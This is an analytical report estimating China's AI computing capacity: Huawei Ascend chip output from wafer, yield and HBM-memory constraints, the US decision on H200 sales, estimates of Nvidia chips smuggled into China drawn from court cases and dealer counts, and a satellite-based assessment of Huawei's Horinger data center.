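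The true number could still be much higher than 470,000, because large customers may get discounts and Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to reserve about 100,000 910Cs for that business and possibly some state-linked projects. But the revenue is very hard to reconcile with Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips, which would have had to sell for an average of $37,500 each.

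In September 2026, Huawei also said that more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes" were in service, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is a CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Since some of those chips date from 2026, the total is consistent with both Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis' figures for 2025.

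### From wafers to finished chips

To estimate output from factory capacity, an analyst starts with the number of wafers that SMIC could devote to Ascends. Each wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's logic dies. Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 of these wafers a month and 40% of the dies work:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 0.40 = 7.7 million good dies a year

That is enough for 3.8 million 910Cs, or 1.9 million if only 20% of the dies work. If a quarter of the packages then fail during assembly, as industry sources told CSIS, the totals fall to about 2.9 million and 1.4 million.

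SemiAnalysis also uses the figure of 20,000 wafers but writes that this would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". It probably meant per year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, and at a 40% yield about 640,000 of them would work.

Huawei's AI chip output depends heavily on how much of SMIC's capacity goes to Ascends. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could get in a year, before packaging losses.

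| Wafers a month for Ascends | 910Cs at 20% yield | 910Cs at 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96,000 | 192,000 |
| 5,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| 20,000 | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |
| 45,000 | 4.3 million | 8.6 million |

Making Kessler's 200,000 chips would take about 1,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025 as 45,000 a month. An analyst who doesn't know how many of those wafers go to Ascends can therefore justify almost any published figure, much as American analysts could when they estimated Soviet bomber production from a plant's floor space. SemiAnalysis believed that SMIC was giving Ascends a fairly small share in 2025 because phone processors were better business. But even a small share could produce many Ascends, since at a 40% yield, a million good dies a year would take about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6% of that capacity.

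### Why yield falls as dies grow

Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometer process are below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. These figures could all be right, because yields vary with die size, even at the same factory and on the same process.

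If defects fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is given by a simple formula:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. Doubling the area squares the yield, so 70% becomes 49%. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimeters would work on the same process. The same defect rate, about 0.26 per square centimeter, gives these results for Huawei's AI chips:

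| Die | Area (square millimeters) | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | about 14 |

A wafer would supply 25 of the newer two-die 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 contains less silicon, but Huawei would still get about twice as much working silicon from a wafer of 950s. This may be why the 950, its 2026 chip, has a lower peak speed than the 910C. CFR took the lower speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips.

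The 70% is Epoch's assumption. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and because a designer can sometimes switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower chip. A yield of 20 to 40% for the 910C's dies is therefore plausible, but that range alone changes the output estimate by a factor of two.

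### Estimating a factory's capacity

SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometer capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometer and more advanced chips by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometer capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also puts 2025 capacity for all chips at 22 nanometers and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' 2025 figure is near the top of that range, even though it counts only 7-nanometer and more advanced chips.

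Analysts can estimate capacity from the equipment a factory has bought. The most useful machines to count are the lithography scanners that project circuit patterns onto the wafer, because each wafer must pass through them many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner can expose 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time. It makes about 100,000 exposures a month. Ten scanners can then process about 34,000 wafers a month if each finished wafer needs 30 exposures, or about 25,000 if each needs 40. SMIC prints its finest patterns in several passes, so an analyst who assumes too few exposures will overestimate its capacity.

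Equipment makers' financial reports and trade records show roughly how much chipmaking equipment China buys. According to SemiAnalysis, many key Japanese suppliers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China in 2025. It also estimated that Huawei and its affiliated factories spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer.

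Spending on equipment can overstate what a factory can produce. Chinese companies have ordered years' worth of machines ahead of new export controls, so some may still be in storage. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei bought some of its equipment to take apart and copy. A scanner that can make 7-nanometer chips can also make older ones, and customs records don't show which it will make. Recorded spending can also understate capacity, since a machine can reach China through a third country.

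Satellite images show a new plant's size and construction progress, which suggest how much cleanroom space it has and when it could open. As with data centers, the images do not show the machines inside. SemiAnalysis reported large new cleanrooms in Huawei's network of factories and said these plants might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware still described two of Huawei's dedicated plants as additions and said it was unclear who owned them.

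### The HBM stockpile

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of HBM. Huawei cannot finish a 910C without those stacks, however many logic dies it has. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies obtained 13 million foreign stacks, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight per chip.

Samsung sent about 7 million of those stacks in the month between December 2, 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the date the controls took full effect. The press had reported on the controls for months before the announcement, which gave Chinese buyers plenty of time to order.

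SemiAnalysis thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips for lack of memory. For 2026 it forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it could get all the memory it wanted.

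This forecast for 2026 was much too low, since IDC counted 572,000 Ascends shipped in the first six months. Huawei still had some foreign memory, and it had also designed the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use something close to LPDDR instead of HBM. LPDDR is the cheaper, slower memory found in phones, and CXMT already made it in large quantities. SemiAnalysis had considered this option and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C, but Huawei intends it for processing prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth.

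To forecast 2026, Epoch AI had to work out how much of the stockpile was left:

- Chinese companies had 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 208 million gigabytes. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes. Epoch assumes that one package in five failed, so Huawei would have used up about 122 million.
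- That leaves 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same packaging losses.

The number of stacks left over is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Huawei had enough left for 150,000 chips if it got 70% of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it got 90%.

Epoch then adds 150,000 910Cs, assuming that memory smuggled into China in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make that many more in 2026. It estimates the amount smuggled from the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved, treating everything they earned above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch calls the result "highly speculative". SemiAnalysis believed this route had closed by September 2025, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed them, but it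 thought there could be other routes.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch matches each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The 950DT is the version of the 950 with HBM, and XMC is a smaller Chinese memory maker. The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by the chip's peak speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.5 for a 950 and 0.76 for a 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
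|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled HBM, including stock saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the difference could come from a slightly higher speed for the 910C. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips would average six to seven times the arithmetic speed. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

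Huawei does somewhat better by memory bandwidth. The chips in the table have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, which would be between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's total.

Half of Epoch's total of 1.5 million units is Huawei's own production target of 750,000 950PRs, as reported in the press, so that half is not really an independent estimate. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure is also a company plan, so the match adds little evidence.

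The number of 950DTs with Chinese memory is Epoch's own calculation, and it is sensitive to timing. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high, with enough Chinese HBM for almost a million 950DTs. The assumptions seem reasonable for a factory growing this quickly, but if CXMT expanded several months sooner than Epoch assumes, the estimate could be far too low.

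Even if the error were larger and Huawei made 700,000 more 950DTs than estimated, its output would still be only about 1.2 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's.

### Actual shipments and DeepSeek's order

To reach 1.5 million chips in 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. IDC expects all suppliers' AI chip shipments in China to grow 19% this year, from about 4 million, which leaves around 2.75 million for the second half. If Huawei keeps its 28% share, it will ship about 770,000 in that half and 1.34 million for the year. It could ship more, since it planned to begin full-scale shipments of the 950PR in the second half and to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter.

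A reported DeepSeek purchase offers a rough check on how many 950DT chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, reports that a shortage of memory and other parts could limit 950DT production to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Filling the order could take more than a year.

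This fits Epoch's estimate of 320,000 950DTs, of which DeepSeek's order would take half. Epoch assumes that Huawei will ship a version with 96 gigabytes of memory. If DeepSeek wants the 144-gigabyte version, its 160,000 chips would need about 23 million gigabytes, as much as all 240,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a shortage of components.

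The order provides no information about the 950PR or the 910C, which make up almost four-fifths of Epoch's total, and it is only a plan. *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, The Next Web's summary of the same Bloomberg reporting, says the order's size and chip model are undisclosed. It also says the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, so Huawei may not need to deliver many of the chips in 2026.

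### The estimates behind the H200 decision

CFR reports that the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China partly because of fears that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that officials believed Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. They also thought its CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

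If both beliefs were right, there was a good case for selling the H200. Controls would no longer keep much computing power from China, but they would still cost Nvidia sales and push Chinese developers toward Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the controls give Huawei a $50 billion market.

The officials' production figure was at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025, given six months earlier. It is close to the wafer calculation's result for 20,000 wafers a month, so the officials may have started from factory capacity and not allowed for memory. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice the stockpile, and Huawei had already used most of its share. Nothing in IDC's count for the first half of 2026 suggests that Huawei will come close to making that many.

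The comparison between the two systems has better support. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, the CloudMatrix's 384 chips have a combined peak of about 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, against 162 quadrillion for an NVL72 with B200 chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, which the 910C does not support directly, the NVL72 reaches about 324 quadrillion, slightly ahead of the CloudMatrix. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to match one Nvidia rack, and it has far fewer chips. CFR calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as CFR's central forecast, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of their larger successors by 2027. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 racks if every chip it makes in those three years went into one.

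CFR concluded that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia, so its progress could not justify looser export controls. Its central forecast is that Huawei's output of computing power will be 1% of Nvidia's in 2027, down from under 3% in 2025. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. They would have the computing power of 3 million H100s, more than three times what Epoch estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

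The administration was worried about the Chinese market, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output does not fully address its concern. The two companies are close in China, where Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, by IDC's count. Huawei's Eric Xu has since claimed that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

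CFR's stronger argument is that China's demand for computing power is growing faster than Huawei can supply it. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of the 950PR had risen about 20%, which supports this. As long as Chinese companies are short of chips, they would mostly buy H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, not instead of them.

So far, China has not received H200s on the scale CFR feared. Beijing gave ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba permission to import them in January 2026, according to HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon*. In May, Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported that customs disputes and American conditions on their use were blocking deliveries. IDC did not say how many of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H200s. Even if all of them were H200s, Nvidia would have been selling them at less than half the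 rate needed to reach 3 million in a year.

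## Nvidia chips smuggled into China: estimates from court cases and dealers

Smugglers had brought Nvidia chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about three-quarters of the total computing power of the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

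Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold, but many pass through server makers, distributors or cloud companies before anyone uses them. Along the way, some go to buyers that US rules bar from having them, which officials call diversion. Outsiders learn about diversion mainly from prosecutors and journalists, who presumably find only part of it.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up alleged diversions outside China, then corrected for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second gave 700,000.

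Both methods use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst considers plausible, then calculates the total. It repeats both steps many thousands of times, and the resulting totals give a median and an interval.

### Adding up the alleged diversions

Epoch's list has 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, and two of them account for about 90% of the computing power. The rows don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding.

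| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Two Singapore cases | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The two largest cases have H100e totals higher than their chip counts because many of the chips were thought to be Blackwell B200s, which count as about 2.5 H100e each.

A smuggling case can involve far more chips than actually reached China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in a case that prosecutors described as smuggling $160 million of chips. He had agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s for that amount, The Wire China reports. The US attorney said that investigators had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).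 Epoch counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China, which is about a quarter of the order.

Singapore prosecutors have charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore does not have to enforce American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. The men could therefore be convicted without proof that the servers reached China.

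### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

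The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count, so that the real servers would seem never to have left. Sun allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. The alleged trick was much like the repeated flypasts at the 1955 Soviet air show.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of them reached China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, the only period for which they give an explicit figure. At Epoch's average price, that is about 16,000 chips or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of what the table shows for the case. But prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's servers went to China, because it had no way to store or use so many. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

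That reading is reasonable, though the allegations are imprecise. In the same press release, an FBI official, probably speaking loosely, referred to "hundreds of servers", but $510 million would buy about 2,000 at Epoch's prices.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but published accounts don't give the number of servers he admitted diverting. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start on November 2, and there appears to have been no verdict by late November.

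Supermicro told Fortune (2026) the indictment did not name it or its chief executive. It has since cut ties with all three men. In August, after an independent review, it said its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that investigators traced servers through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

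### Megaspeed's missing processors

Epoch's second-largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers and rents them out from data centers elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia's inspectors had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch's estimate comes from the difference of about 50,000.

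The import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. More than half of the imported hardware was from the Blackwell line, but the inspectors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If "more than half" refers to processors, the customs records show fewer than 68,000 older chips, while the inspectors would have found over 80,000. In that case, either the records missed some imports or the inspectors and customs officials counted different equipment.

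A missing processor could also be somewhere other than China. A batch had arrived about a month before Bloomberg's report, so some equipment may still have been in boxes. Some could have been at sites the inspectors didn't visit, or Megaspeed could have sold it to a lawful buyer. A server that entered Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia might appear in both countries' import records. Epoch therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

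Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, Tom's Hardware reported. The US government later disclosed that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. In November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its processors, but did not say how many it owned.

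No government has said publicly that the missing processors are in China. Malaysian officials have not established whether Megaspeed's subsidiary re-exported any, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence they had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, but the country's prime minister said officials had found no basis for prosecuting the company's former chief executive, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

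On November 23 the Commerce Department said it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, the trade blacklist that also covers Huawei. In the rule, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

The location of these chips may matter less to China's AI companies than to prosecutors, because a Chinese company could be using the missing 50,000 even if they are still in Malaysia. Megaspeed rents capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites, according to the summary of Bloomberg's report, and US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips.

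### What customs and trade records can show

Importers normally have to declare what is in a shipment, what it is worth, and who sent it. Firms such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data compile these declarations and sell access to them. The records are good evidence of what a large company openly brought into a country, although totals can differ between databases. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion of Megaspeed's purchases. Two months later Bloomberg, using Big Trade Data, put the company's imports at $4.6 billion at least.

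Declarations are much less useful for tracking goods that someone wants to hide. Hsu's shipments were declared as adapters and computer servers, and Chinese dealers have told reporters they label chips as tea or toys. Searches of trade records therefore tend to find small amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of what Company-1 bought. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments worth $642,060, including 24 A100s that a company in Vietnam sent to Hong Kong.

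National trade statistics cover larger flows. Taiwan assembles many of the world's AI servers, so a sudden rise in its server exports to Malaysia could be an early sign of diversion, and an analyst could check it against Malaysia's import figures. But Malaysia is also building real data centers, and the trade totals include servers without restricted chips. Even after subtracting everything those data centers had installed, the analyst would not know whether the rest had gone to China, was in storage or had moved lawfully to a third country. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to track each shipment of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

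Sales figures can also be misleading. Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue in 2024, which led many people to suspect smuggling. Nvidia replied that customers use Singapore for billing, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of that fiscal year's revenue.

Documents from inside China are better evidence that chips arrived. Bloomberg found tax invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese server company, had sold about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips to a buyer in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At eight chips per server, that is roughly 2,400 chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. Some purchases it describes were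 of A100s, which China could buy legally until October 2022, so a recent contract for them could involve old stock rather than smuggled chips.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch has to guess what share of smuggling anyone has detected. Dividing the 282,000 H100e of alleged diversions by different rates shows how much depends on the guess:

| Detection rate | Implied total, before other corrections |
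|---|---|
| 80% | about 350,000 H100e |
| 25% | about 1.1 million H100e |
| 10% | about 2.8 million H100e |

Epoch first reduces the 282,000 to allow for chips that never reached China and for inaccurate reporting. As an illustration, the middle of Epoch's ranges would mean that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed processors reached China. Adding the other cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch's middle assumption that reports are 80% accurate lowers this to about 150,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 24.5% raises it to about 620,000. Epoch's own result, from a full simulation, is fairly close, with a median of 530,000.

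Epoch gives the detection rate as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. In the simple division, using 60% instead of 80% gives 470,000 H100e instead of 350,000, so the difference mostly affects the low end of the estimate. The footnote probably describes the actual model, because its median of 24.5% matches a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetrical in ratios) with a 90% interval of 10 to 60%. An interval of 10 to 80% would give a median of about 28%.

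There is no direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that investigators should find a larger share of smuggled chips than of smuggled drugs, because catching one repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. But few people are looking for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls had six control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

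The lowest detection rates imply a lot of unseen smuggling. If the total is 2.8 million, undetected smugglers must have moved about 18 times as much computing power as the whole alleged Supermicro scheme. Many small operations might have escaped notice, but 18 schemes of that size are unlikely to have done so. Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, so the detected share of computing power may be higher than the detected share of cases.

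### Counting the dealers

Epoch's second method works because dealers in China can advertise export-controlled chips, which are not illegal to sell there. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. The next month The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips.

For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. Middle values, about 75 dealers selling about 1,600 chips each, give about 120,000. To account for chips that buyers import without a dealer, Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which would raise 120,000 to about 146,000.

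Fewer news reports gave a number of dealers in 2025, and the market could have grown or shrunk, so Epoch widened its estimate to between 20 and 200 dealers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in those months, and that one dealer sold almost $400 million of them. Nvidia's chief executive has maintained there is no evidence of diversion, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

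This method can easily count chips twice, because when one dealer sells to another, both report the sale. A shop that claims to have hundreds of chips may also be planning to find them only after a customer pays. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

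One dealer told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. That is enough to run finished models or train small ones, but a leading laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips in one place. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia says it does not service or repair restricted chips, so smuggled ones may be harder to keep running.

Epoch combined its two methods by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined estimate has a low end of 290,000 H100e, higher than that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging narrows the range in this way when the two methods' errors are independent. But five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of dealer evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

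### Three estimates that share evidence

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. In a June 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also argued that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is a much firmer claim than their range supports.

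ChinaTalk published a smuggling estimate in the spring of 2026, shortly before Epoch did. The table uses Epoch's comparison of the medians. To convert the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips to H100e, Epoch assumed that about a third were older A100s, while ChinaTalk counted them all as H100-class chips.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 169,000 |
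| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

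The three estimates do not independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and built a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch took its range for the number of dealers in 2024, and most of its range for their sales, from CNAS. Both later models also use the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, gave Epoch feedback on its work.

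ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro indictment became public. Zakaria then raised the model's lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. The model was already supposed to allow for undiscovered smuggling, so a 30% increase after one indictment suggests the allowance was too small, even though an unexpectedly large case is a good reason to raise an estimate. ChinaTalk warned that each new piece of evidence could change the result a lot.

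In 2025, US officials gave Bloomberg a much lower estimate of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all of China, according to RCR Wireless. People familiar with the official investigations also doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The 25,000 figure is hard to defend because the Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025, enough to hold about 16,000 chips. The officials may have counted only chips they could confirm.

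### Tracking chips after the sale

Grunewald and Fist recommend requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department when they export, re-export or sell a controlled chip. They also want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. With either system, investigators could start from a missing chip's serial number instead of from the difference between two totals.

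Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required a license to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. License applications should give the government a better record of who is buying chips there, but a buyer can still lie about where the chips will end up, as Company-1 allegedly did.

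## Huawei's Horinger data center: computing capacity read from satellite images

A single AI chip is easy to hide, but 100,000 of them in one place need a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses these photographs to estimate a data center's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), last updated on November 6, covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It puts the campus at 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, and 81,000 H100e of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the campus as one of China's largest AI data centers. But it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

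### From fans to chips

Analysts first have to find the site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they usually start from news reports, company announcements, social media or older databases. If these give only a city or county, analysts search satellite pictures of the area by hand. They found a group of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, because the buildings looked like ones they already knew in Indiana.

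An AI data center can look much like a warehouse from above. Analysts tell them apart by looking around the building for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

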